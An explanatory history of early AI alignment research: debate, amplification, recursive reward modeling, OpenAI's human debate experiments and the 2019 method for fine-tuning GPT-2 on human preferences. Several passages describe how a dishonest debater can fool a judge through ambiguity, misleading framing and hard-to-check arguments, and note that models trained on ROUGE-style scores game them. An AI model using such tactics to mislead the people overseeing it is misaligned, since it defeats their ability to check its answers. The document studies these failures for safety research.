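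Irving and colleagues described this gain in the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. When a judge approves or rejects a single proposed answer, the method can solve problems whose solutions are easy to check, like the round trip through a network. If an opponent may object once, the question becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\, H(q, x, y)$$

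This asks whether there is an answer $x$ to the question $q$ that the judge $H$ would accept whatever objection $y$ the opponent raised. Each further round adds another move and objection. When the number of rounds can grow moderately with the length of the question, perfect debaters and a quick, error-free judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The researchers presented this only as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and trained systems do not play perfectly.

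The debate proposal depends on the researchers' central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They listed several reasons why this might be false. People tend to accept arguments that fit what they already believe. Some subjects need concepts that the judge doesn't have, and some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. The researchers also conceded that training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They hoped that honest play would win because each system gains by exposing the other's tricks.

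Irving and colleagues kept the reward model from 2017, which in debate would predict the judge's verdicts. It could be less capable than the debaters, as long as judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

In amplification, a person, or a model that imitates one, has to think of the right subquestions, which independent copies of the system then answer. In debate, an opponent trying to win looks for flaws in the answer, which helps when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to choose from. For example, if the judge can rank any two holiday destinations, debate needs only two statements to find the best one, whereas amplification has to narrow the list down over several levels of questions.

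### Recursive reward modeling

The DeepMind agenda applies the 2017 method repeatedly. An agent first learns a fairly easy task from human feedback. It then helps people evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues call this a form of amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would be slow and expensive, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book, and most educated people could judge the results, so the helpers can learn from ordinary human feedback.

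If the helpers leave out some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may do anything with that aspect. A small mistake in one agent could also lead to a larger one in the agent it helps to train. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow or shrink along the chain.

### From helping the judge to language

In all three schemes, the helpers have to tell people something. Subquestions about a transport system, objections to a holiday plan and the summary of a novel are naturally text, though none of the schemes strictly requires text. The amplification paper is about answering questions in general, and it mentions language models only in passing, as something that predicting human decisions on realistic tasks might require. Irving and colleagues wrote in May 2018 that their eventual goal was debate in natural language, but that open-ended dialogue systems were still far from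 human performance and difficult even to evaluate, so they began with debates about images.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), co-written by Irving and Christiano, explicitly argues that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling require people and models to communicate interactively. It also notes that people communicate complex ideas in natural language. Ziegler and colleagues didn't think the language models of the time could carry out these schemes in full. Training GPT-2 on human comparisons was a step towards them.

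The debate paper had named natural language as its goal 16 months before the GPT-2 paper appeared. This supports the reasons the GPT-2 paper gives for moving to language, which the researchers could otherwise have come up with after running the experiments.

Ziegler and colleagues also had a reason that didn't depend on AI helping the judge. They expected that people would need language to specify complex goals for AI in the real world, because language is a rich medium for concepts that involve values. Simple goals don't require it, and choices between videos were enough to teach the backflip in 2017. But the trade-off between a cheaper transport system and several years of roadworks is hard to show in a clip, and people would normally settle it by talking. The claim is plausible for goals of that kind, though Ziegler and colleagues didn't test it.

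### Poor automatic scores for text

There was also a practical reason, which didn't depend on anyone ever building superhuman AI. Researchers had been training language systems by reinforcement learning for several years, mostly with rewards a program could compute. For summaries, the usual reward was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Translation researchers used a similar score called BLEU.

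Such scores don't measure whether a text is true or useful. Suppose the reference summary is "The court rejected the appeal." The summary "The court accepted the appeal" has four of its five words and says the opposite. "Judges threw out the case" has the right meaning but shares only the word "the". Averaged over many texts, the score may still roughly show which system is better, but it works less well as a training goal because the policy learns whatever raises the count. Ziegler and colleagues cite a summarisation study in which earlier researchers concluded that optimising for ROUGE alone can make a model worse. The DeepMind agenda also gives BLEU as an example of a measure that does not match what people intend and leads to degenerate results when a system optimises it directly.

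Ziegler and colleagues also thought that imitating human-written text was not enough. A model learns from human writing, but when it generates text, it continues from what it has already written, including its mistakes. The longer the text, the further it can drift from anything it saw in training. This problem is severe in dialogue, where the goal is also hard to define without the person taking part. Reinforcement learning can correct a model on its own output, but it needs a reward, which people have to provide if no program can provide a good one.

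This reasoning assumes only that people can judge text better than existing programs can. It would have been enough to justify the GPT-2 experiments, and a researcher with no interest in advanced AI could accept it. Ziegler and colleagues gave both reasons without ranking them, so the 2019 paper doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### Reasons given later

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that after the 2017 paper he had planned to build a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype with them by the end of that year. He thought language was the most important domain for studying both learning from human feedback and alignment in general. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, agreed and was more certain. He wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate.

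This agrees with the 2018 papers and adds that OpenAI's researchers were planning the move well before GPT-2 existed. But Christiano did not explain in 2023 why language seemed so important. The detailed reasons are in the papers from the time.

He later explained why it was worth trying the plain method first, if they expected it to fail on tasks that people can't judge. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong with it later. Amplification and similar schemes also learn from expensive feedback, so a working basic version would remove that objection and provide parts that these more ambitious schemes need.

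He gave Patel a similar reason in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He described training on human preferences as "a step in some progression", perhaps not the last one. He thought that someone would have done it eventually, and that the work mainly made it happen sooner.

Both accounts were written after RLHF had become well known, and the 2023 post defends the research against people who thought it had done harm, so the accounts may make the story neater than it was. But documents from 2018 and 2019 support the central point, that the researchers saw human feedback on text as preparation for amplification and debate.

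### Objections to the argument

In 2016 Christiano noted that several researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the alignment problem, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought people would most likely need a far deeper understanding of intelligence to build an aligned AI, and would be in serious trouble if they built AGI without it. If they were right, better feedback on text would only advance an approach that could not succeed.

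Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the proof has to rule out every approach anyone might think of. He knew of no argument against prosaic alignment that came close to this standard. He added that the work would be useful even if MIRI's researchers were right. It might show why the problem is so hard, and strong evidence of that could persuade AI developers to change course or start serious talks on coordination.

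The reply works against someone who is certain that prosaic alignment must fail. It is weaker against someone who thinks failure is only likely and would rather work on theory, since researchers might use their time better than on a small chance of success. In 2023 Christiano accepted that if the whole approach were impractical, most of the benefits he claimed for his research would not be real, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was. Most of the arguments he had heard concerned systems well beyond human level, and he saw no clear reason to expect the problems to begin soon after systems passed human level.

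Leike and colleagues at DeepMind agreed that people should train AI on evaluations and that the evaluators would eventually need help from AI, but their research agenda did not make language the obvious next domain. It lists natural language as one of ten approaches that might help reward modeling to scale, along with online feedback, adversarial training and others. It generally describes an agent acting in an environment, for instance by operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. The AI helpers in its examples work mostly with language, summarising novels and reviewing research papers, but they use it to assist the evaluator.

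Two groups could share the main premises about supervision and still disagree on where to experiment next. A researcher who expects to need helpers that can talk one day can reasonably keep working on games until such helpers are possible. OpenAI's group was more convinced that language was the important domain, and by 2019 it also had a pretrained model that could write passable English before anyone gave it feedback. Irving and colleagues had no such model when they turned to images.

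## What did OpenAI's Reflection team do in 2018 and 2019?

OpenAI first tried to train a language model on human feedback in mid-2017, about the time that the Atari and robot results appeared. Christiano built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, who later became first author of the GPT-2 paper. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of model that processes text one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. GPT-2 is a transformer, a newer design that can access earlier tokens directly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He gave no results, so the problem could have been the weak language model, the feedback method or both.

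### From a prototype to a team

Christiano later judged his timetable, which called for a language version by mid-2018 and an amplification prototype by the end of that year, about 2.5 times too optimistic. The publication dates roughly match that estimate for the language version. His mid-2018 target was about 12 months after the June 2017 paper, and the GPT-2 preference paper came out 27 months after it, or 2.25 times as long. The same factor of 2.5 would extend the 18 months planned for the amplification prototype to 45 and move its date to early 2021.

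In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started what Christiano calls a larger team to fine-tune language models. Daniel Ziegler, later the first author of the 2019 paper, described the team in *PhD or programming?*, a podcast interview published that November (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had been at OpenAI for about four months, as the safety team's first research engineer. The safety team had about six people, with a couple more due to join, and roughly four of the six worked on natural language. Until then a typical project had occupied one researcher, or "one researcher and a half".

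Ziegler's job was to turn the researchers' ideas into working prototypes, which gave Christiano and Irving more time to think about the alignment schemes. The team had also just advertised for a software engineer, with no machine learning experience required, to build things like a website for collecting human training data and tools for managing experiments. This fits Christiano's recollection that the project needed a lot of new infrastructure for working with language models because it ran in parallel with the development of GPT-2, which OpenAI did not announce until February 2019.

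In 2018 Ziegler said the team was "starting pretty simple" and had nothing groundbreaking yet. But he thought language models were becoming surprisingly good, and that starting early would give the team more time to make its alignment ideas work with them. He called the earlier tasks toys because, he said, nobody cares about making an agent do a backflip. His account is useful because he gave it before the work had succeeded. It agrees with Christiano's on the main points, including that the language work was under way in 2018.

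Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Christiano doesn't date the change, but Irving was still one of the main researchers on a project in the second half of 2019. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he said he was still working on debate and "building up towards it". Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and was succeeded by Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind.

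### The name and the other safety teams

The name "Reflection" appears in slides for a talk on 24 April 2019, where Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, divided the organisation into capability, safety and policy, and safety into four subteams:

| Subteam | Its work |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Learn what people want by asking them questions |
| Clarity | Interpret what goes on inside neural networks |
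| Robustness | Find out what can still go wrong when a system trains for the right objective, such as accidents during training or bad behaviour on unusual inputs |
| Foresight | Study how neural networks scale, to help predict if and when AGI might arrive |

The name Reflection refers to answers that people would endorse "after reflection". It isn't clear when the group adopted it. Ziegler spoke of the safety team in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, an interview from March 2019, introduces Irving as a member of the AI safety team, so the people who did the work in 2018 may not have called themselves Reflection yet. OpenAI later renamed the group the Alignment team.

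The basic method Irving described for the team was the 2017 method, and he used the same term, "reward predictor". In his next slides, he again argued for having AI systems help with supervision once they pass human level, through amplification, debate or DeepMind's recursive reward modeling.

The team had to get plain human feedback working on text and find out whether the schemes meant to follow it could work at all. GPT-2 was good enough for the first job, but the team worked on the second without language models throughout this period.

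### Debates about pixels

No model in 2018 could argue reliably in ordinary language. In March 2019, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that all the debate experiments so far had used images "because it's easier".

The 2018 debate paper used MNIST, a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. The judge was a deliberately weak neural network, trained to recognise digits from only a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters could see the whole picture. One argued for the true digit. The other had to name a false digit in advance, such as an eight when the picture showed a seven, and argue for that. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge then decided between them using only the revealed pixels.

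Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues had not retrained the judge. The improvement came from debaters that played only to win, because in this game the honest side had better pixels to show.

The experiment demonstrated the mechanism, but only in a narrow setting. A debater could mislead the judge by choosing unrepresentative pixels, but it could not invent a pixel, so every statement in the debate was true. The judge was a fixed program, without a person's prejudices or misunderstandings. Most of the reasons the researchers had given for doubting debate concern false statements or the flaws of human judges.

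In May 2018 Irving and colleagues also released a website where people could try a version of the game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that a human judge can't see. One player tells the truth and the other lies. Both can say anything and draw rectangles for the judge where they claim an ear or a paw is. At the end, each player may reveal a single pixel, the only information in the debate that can't be false.

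Suppose the honest player points out a long, floppy ear. The liar draws a rectangle around part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replies that part of the cat's head would then be in a certain spot, where there are bricks. The liar says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest player answers that there should then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the whole rectangle is one colour. A single pixel can now refute the liar's claim, so the liar gives up.

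The honest player won most of these informal games, but the researchers didn't trust the result. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is harder for someone inventing a cat than for someone describing a real dog. This trick works on people who are slow to make up details, but an AI system might lie as fluently as it tells the truth.

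### Amplification on small problems

In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five algorithmic problems. In one, the system receives a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and has to work out where a given item ends up after applying the rule up to 64 times. The question of where an item is after 64 moves splits into where it is after 32 moves and where an item starting from there is after another 32. Six halvings reduce the question to a single move, which the rule gives directly. Other problems involved the final value of a variable after a list of 64 assignments and the shortest route through a network of 64 points.

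A short program stood in for the person who splits up the questions. The system was never given correct answers to the hard questions. It learned to answer them by building on its own answers to easier ones, which took only modestly longer than ordinary training on the correct answers. Errors in the easy answers could have spread to the harder ones and ruined them, but this didn't happen on these problems, so the experiment showed that the training process can be stable.

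But the program always divided the question perfectly, so it remained unclear whether people could do the same with real questions. Ziegler pointed to another organisation, Ought, for evidence on this. Ought had people answer questions in small pieces, each person thinking only briefly, and he expected its results to be very useful to OpenAI's team.

### The call for social scientists

In February 2019 Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which proposed a way to study debate on realistic questions before models could take part. Two people would argue in place of the AI debaters and a third would judge, with no machine learning involved. Researchers who study how people use computers have long used a similar method, in which a hidden person produces the responses of a machine that doesn't exist yet, but here participants would know that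 people had replaced the machines.

They gave a simple argument for prioritizing such experiments. If people answered every question about their values reliably, the only uncertainty in learning those values would be about the machine learning. But people have biases and limited knowledge, and they can't think through every problem. How much this matters is a question about people that experiments can address now.

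Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief could reach conclusions he would never have found alone, while one who accepts anything that flatters his prejudices would train the debaters to flatter them. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability and could fail badly with the rest. In his April slides, Irving called this mostly an educated guess, which Christiano shared, and said that people seemed close to the threshold.

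He offered a speculative reason why this might not be a coincidence. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then people took over the world within about 70,000 years. Perhaps human reasoning had just crossed a similar threshold. If so, people would be only slightly above it, and the margin of safety would be thin. He suggested measuring the margin on questions with known answers by rewarding debaters more for winning with a lie than for winning with the truth, and raising the difference until honesty began to lose.

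The proposed experiments are hard to design. The experimenter needs to know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to sound plausible. The debaters need to know much more than the judge. They also have to be good at lying, because a dishonest debater who loses from lack of practice makes debate look safer than it is. Experts in a subject rarely have practice at building a consistent false case. The paper predicted that these conflicting requirements would force researchers to start with artificial tasks and run many different experiments.

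They also described two informal debates about theoretical computer science among people at OpenAI, with laypeople as judges. The first was about whether two classes of problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Even a layperson who sat with the debaters while they wrote the transcript, but hardly took part, believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. The second was about how fast a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logic problem, and the judge could interrupt with questions throughout. All the judges in this debate, including several who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater.

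Two debates on different topics can't establish that interruptions help, but they do show how a true argument can lose. The only flaw in the honest debater's case in the first debate was that it answered a question the judge wasn't asking.

Irving and Askell expected that aligning a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people, and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. The 2017 Atari agents had needed 5,500 comparisons per game. OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists for this work, according to the April slides.

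### The Reflection-Humans debates

In the second half of 2019, a part of the team called Reflection-Humans ran such debates in earnest. The main researchers were Beth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang, and contractors also took part. Barnes told AXRP (2021) that she had earlier been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist.

If a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to be glib rather than careful. A reward model trained on laypeople's judgments would give an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics the same incentive. So in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for rules under which a layperson can get good answers from experts. Developers might then train models under the same rules. If nobody could make this approach work with people, it would probably not work with stronger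 systems either.

At first two debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be true or false. The workers rushed through the task, so the researchers then used smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

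The team set aside statistical comparisons for the time being and chose a target that was easier to check. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Honest debaters should win because the rules favour them, and participants should be able to feel that advantage.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. A typical one asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The group had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as a judge of superhuman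 systems would.

In theory, an honest debater wins by finding the weak point in the other side's case and pressing it. In the free-text debates, the liar often evaded such pressure by ignoring a question, pretending not to understand it or asking another. The judge soon lost track of which objections were still open, and the debaters ended up repeating their best points. The researchers therefore narrowed the debate each round. The debaters picked one disputed claim, the next round dealt only with that claim, and whoever won the final round won the whole debate.

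They also saw that a debater had an advantage if the judge adopted its framing of the problem. A dishonest debater could break the problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framing. The new rules had both sides present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's, so that the honest debater would not spend the whole debate on the defensive.

Narrowing the debate made ambiguity a problem, because arguments now had to fit into 250 characters and short statements can mean several things. One dishonest argument claimed that when the air inside an iceberg escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" can mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone, which does increase, or by the ice and the air together, which doesn't. The liar needed the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement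 increases and the second to conclude that the water spills over. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the liar could claim to have intended the other meaning. The judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because the honest debater had the same 250-character limit.

Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who doesn't know what has happened since, and may show the judge the answer. In the iceberg case, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says no, he attacks the conclusion, because more water under the ice alone doesn't make the tub overflow. If the copy says yes, he attacks the claim, because the air has gone and no longer displaces any water. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning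 happens outside the main debate and takes little of the judge's time.

In the idealised version from complexity theory, cross-examination lets debate solve every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and probably much more. Irving had mentioned in his April slides that two systems that can't coordinate their answers are in theory more informative than one, but the known proofs used mathematical constructions that he thought trained systems would handle badly. Cross-examination was a more natural way to get the same benefit.

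The group could not copy human debaters as it could copy models, so it needed substitutes for copying. Under one rule, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the earlier round, hold the opponent to that answer and continue from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Another rule, which the group had not tried, used teams of two. One partner waits outside and later answers the same question without knowing how the debate has gone. If the other team can tell the two answers apart, it wins. A reader of the write-up noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always issue this challenge, because a blind guess succeeds half the time.

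By the end of the year the rules were elaborate:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, and then both write objections to the other's argument.
2. Each debater concedes or contests the objections against him.
3. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which.
4. When nothing is left to contest, or the debate reaches a set number of rounds, the judge decides the last dispute.

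The judge could assume that one debater was entirely honest. This made the job easier, since the judge only had to catch a debater in a lie instead of weighing two cases. The researchers worried that this assumption might not suit machine learning, because early in training both debaters would probably lie, and a judge who only recognises complete honesty would give them no reward for lying a little less.

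Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical cases, but they didn't report how often judges were right under the new rules. Most of the testing was internal, and the rules were still changing, so there is no good measure of whether the group came close to its 90% target. The recorded failures are more informative, because each came from an actual debate and shows in detail how a liar can win.

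The last problem, arguments that nobody can check, was still open at the end of 2019. The rules assume that an honest debater who sees a false argument can find the false step. Barnes found a counterexample while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that the distances are equal if there is no friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the error.

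A liar can produce such arguments on purpose. Suppose he overstates a very large count by 1,000. When he has to split it into two halves, he puts about 500 of the error into each, and he divides the error the same way at every later split. The honest debater can only estimate the size of each half, so he can't tell which count is further off and must pick one at random. After ten rounds, the liar's count for the remaining piece is off by about one. After a few more it is probably correct, so when they reach a piece small enough to count exactly, his count is right and he wins.

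Irving had already raised the basic difficulty in April 2019. In his example, Alice says that there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob's failure is good evidence only if he is very capable, and the judge has no independent way of knowing whether he is. Irving listed several possible remedies, such as having the debaters argue about whether an answer could be found, and noted drawbacks to most of them. The 2018 theory had avoided the problem by assuming perfect debaters.

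## Which parts of the 2017 method carried over to text, and which changed?

While some members of the Reflection team tested debate with people, others applied plain human feedback to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues published the resulting system in September 2019. Three of the eight authors, Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had worked on the 2018 version with demonstrations. The 2019 team kept the central idea of a reward model fitted to comparisons but changed or removed much of the rest of the method.

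### The 2019 system

The system had four tasks, and each amounted to continuing a text. In two of them the policy received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more, which labelers wanted to be either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In the other two it received up to 500 tokens of a news article or Reddit post, followed by "TL;DR:", which web writers often put before a summary, and it wrote up to 75 tokens. Training had four steps:

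1. The pretrained model writes four texts for each prompt, and a labeler picks the best one.
2. Engineers copy the pretrained model, give the copy a new last layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the labelers' choices. This copy is the reward model.
3. Another copy becomes the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains it on 2 million texts to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty for text unlike what the pretrained model would write.
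4. In the online version, labelers keep judging new texts from the policy while it trains, and the engineers retrain the reward model from time to time. The offline version leaves this step out.

The researchers adjusted GPT-2 before training it on human preferences. For the two style tasks, they first trained it on a large collection of books, using ordinary next-token prediction. For all four tasks, they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Preference training started from this adjusted model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty.

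Compared part by part, the 2017 and 2019 systems look like this:

| Part of the method | 2017, games and robots | 2019, GPT-2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of judgment | Comparisons, no scores | Comparisons, no scores | Kept |
| Options to compare | Two clips; ties allowed | Four texts; no ties | Changed |
| Reward model | Separate from the policy | Separate from the policy | Kept |
| What the reward model scores | Each step; a clip's score is the sum | The whole text, once | Changed |
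| Scale of the scores | Average of 0, fixed spread | Average of 0, spread of 1 | Kept |
| Starting networks | Random | Copies of GPT-2 | Changed |
| Number of reward models | Three, averaged | One | Dropped |
| Choice of questions | Pairs on which the three models disagree | Random samples | Dropped |
| Allowance for random answers | 10% | None | Dropped |
| Policy training | A2C or TRPO | PPO | Changed |
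| Limit on distance from the starting policy | None | KL penalty | Added |
| Timing of labels | Throughout training, at a falling rate | The same, with an offline version for comparison | Kept |
| Synthetic labels as a test | From the task's own reward | From a sentiment classifier | Kept |

### Choosing the best of four

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10, which can at best convey more than a choice between texts does. But two good labelers would often rank texts in much the same order while using the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's ratings into another's. Many ratings could also cluster around 7 and 8, which could let a labeler with a simple strategy pass the quality checks. Ratings drifted during training as well, because labelers got used to the policy's new output.

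The 2017 researchers had also preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people made comparisons more consistently. The 2019 team had a further reason, because drift in people's standards makes it hard to tell whether the policy has improved. In tests with synthetic labels, the team found comparisons almost as useful as exact numbers.

Labelers chose the best of four texts to save reading time. To compare two summaries, a person may have to read 650 tokens, 500 of article and 150 of summary. Four summaries bring the total to 800, which is 23% more, but choosing the best one gives three pairwise results instead of one. It doesn't show how the other three rank against each other. The 2017 team had also chosen its clip length with labelers' time in mind.

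The Bradley-Terry formula extends to four options by adding terms below the line. If the reward model gives the texts scores $r_1$ to $r_4$, the probability that the labeler picks text $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

If four texts score 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the first has a 46% chance of being picked ($e^1 \approx 2.72$ divided by 5.97, the sum of the four exponentials), and the others have chances of about 28%, 17% and 10%. As before, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, though the 2019 paper omits the minus sign, evidently by mistake. If the labeler picks the first text, the loss is 0.79. Training then raises that text's score in proportion to 0.54, the total probability the model had given to the other three, and lowers their scores in proportion to 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. If the labeler picks the last text,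 the loss is 2.29 and the corrections are larger.

The extra options don't change the relative odds of any two texts. The first text is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely to be chosen as the second, whatever the scores of the other two. Christiano and colleagues had noted that their formula for two clips was a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule, a general model of how people choose among any number of options, so the 2019 formula needed no new theory.

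In 2017, contractors could call a tie or decline to compare two clips. Labelers in 2019 had to pick one of four texts, even if all were equally bad. They worked through a company, Scale AI, whereas the 2017 contractors had signed up for slots in a spreadsheet. The 2019 labelers received short instructions and about 100 comparisons made by the researchers. Scale had a small group of trusted labelers answer a large set of test questions, mixed the ones they agreed on into the freelancers' work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. All the test questions used text from the pretrained model, so at first nobody could tell them from real questions, but a freelancer might have noticed the difference once the policy had changed its style.

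### One score for the whole text

The 2017 reward model scored each moment of play separately and added up the scores. This suits a game, where an enemy ship explodes at a particular moment, better than it suits text, where the last word of a summary can make the whole summary false. Christiano and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that some settings would need a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations, and a copy of GPT-2 can compute such a reward.

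Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how OpenAI's released code computes the reward. The account is probably reliable, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models, rebuilt the system and closely matched the original's learning curves on the style tasks. The reward model takes in the prompt and response together and outputs a number after every token. The code uses only the number after the last token, when the model has processed the full prompt and response.

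As a result, the labelers' choices no longer help assign credit to the parts of an episode. The policy gets one score at the end, and its training algorithm has to work out which tokens contributed to it. Like A2C, the algorithm uses a critic, but here the critic is an extra output on the policy network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. The researchers also stopped discounting by setting $\gamma$ to 1. With the 0.99 used in the Atari experiments, the final score would have been discounted to 48% of its value at the first token of a 75-token summary.

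One part of the reward was still hand-written. The researchers cut each continuation at a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and each summary at a line break between its 55th and 75th, so that labelers saw texts that ended sensibly. During training, any text without such a stopping point got a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score.

The 2019 researchers rescaled the reward model's scores, as their 2017 colleagues had done. They ran the reward model on texts from the pretrained GPT-2 and adjusted its scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 2, they would halve every score and subtract 1.5. A score of −1 is then clearly bad, because it is one standard deviation below GPT-2's average. In 2017 the scale of the rewards was arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues could have changed the learning rate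 and the bonus for varied actions instead of rescaling. The scale matters more in 2019 because the system subtracts a penalty from the score, and doubling every score would make the penalty half as strong relative to the score.

### One reward model, copied from GPT-2

The 2017 reward models were small networks with random starting weights. The one for robots had two layers of 64 units. The 2019 reward model started from GPT-2 because judging which summary is accurate requires knowledge of language, which a few thousand comparisons cannot provide. The comparisons then only had to train it on which differences between texts matter to people.

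Ziegler and colleagues trained a large network on little data, which risked overfitting. To limit this, they showed the model each comparison only once, in small batches, so training on 5,000 comparisons took 625 updates. The 2017 researchers had relied on a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

The reward model and the policy both began as copies of GPT-2, so the researchers tried several times to combine them in one network with two outputs. This could have saved computation, and it might have kept the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. None of the attempts worked, because the policy trained on 2 million texts and the reward model on at most 60,000 comparisons. To perform well on both tasks, the shared network would have needed so many passes through the comparisons that it would have memorized them.

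Three parts of the 2017 reward model disappeared. Ziegler and colleagues describe a single reward model instead of an average of three. They drew the four texts at random instead of choosing questions on which several models disagreed. Their loss also drops the assumption that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. Hugging Face likewise describes one reward model in the released code and lists no such error term. The code can't be used to check how OpenAI chose its questions, because it contains nothing for generating labels, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

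The 2019 paper does not explain these omissions, but earlier results probably explain two of them. In 2017, choosing clips by disagreement had helped little and sometimes hurt, and the 2018 Atari team, which included Irving and Amodei, had already gone back to one reward model and random clips. Three copies of a 774-million-parameter network would also have needed far more computation than three small ones. Ziegler and colleagues mention better ways of choosing questions, but only for a later system that would collect labels in large batches.

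The missing error term is harder to explain. The formula already allows for disagreement when two of the four texts are about equally good, as they often are. But it still gives almost no probability to a mistake between a good text and a terrible one, and the 10% allowance in 2017 was meant to cover such mistakes. A similar allowance would have given each of the four texts at least a 2.5% chance of being chosen and limited the loss on one comparison to about 3.7. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would have improved the 2019 reward model.

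### Synthetic labels without a game score

The synthetic labels of 2017 came from the tasks' own rewards. Text has no built-in reward, so the 2019 team had to make one. They trained a small transformer to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and used its log odds that a text is positive as the true reward. The log odds are 0 when the classifier gives a 50% probability that the text is positive, and about 8 when it gives 99.97%.

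In tests on a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a program always chose the continuation with the highest reward from a sentiment classifier. The researchers measured how many choices the method needed to do about as well as training directly on the classifier. Like the 2017 tests, these show whether the method can learn a known goal. But a sentiment classifier is a cruder stand-in for human taste than a game's score is for good play.

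### From A2C and TRPO to PPO

PPO addresses the problem of updates that change the policy too much. In each round of reinforcement learning on text, the policy writes a batch of texts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-expected texts more probable. The scores are evidence about the policy that wrote the texts, so they are weak evidence about the policy after a large update. A large update in the wrong direction can also ruin the policy.

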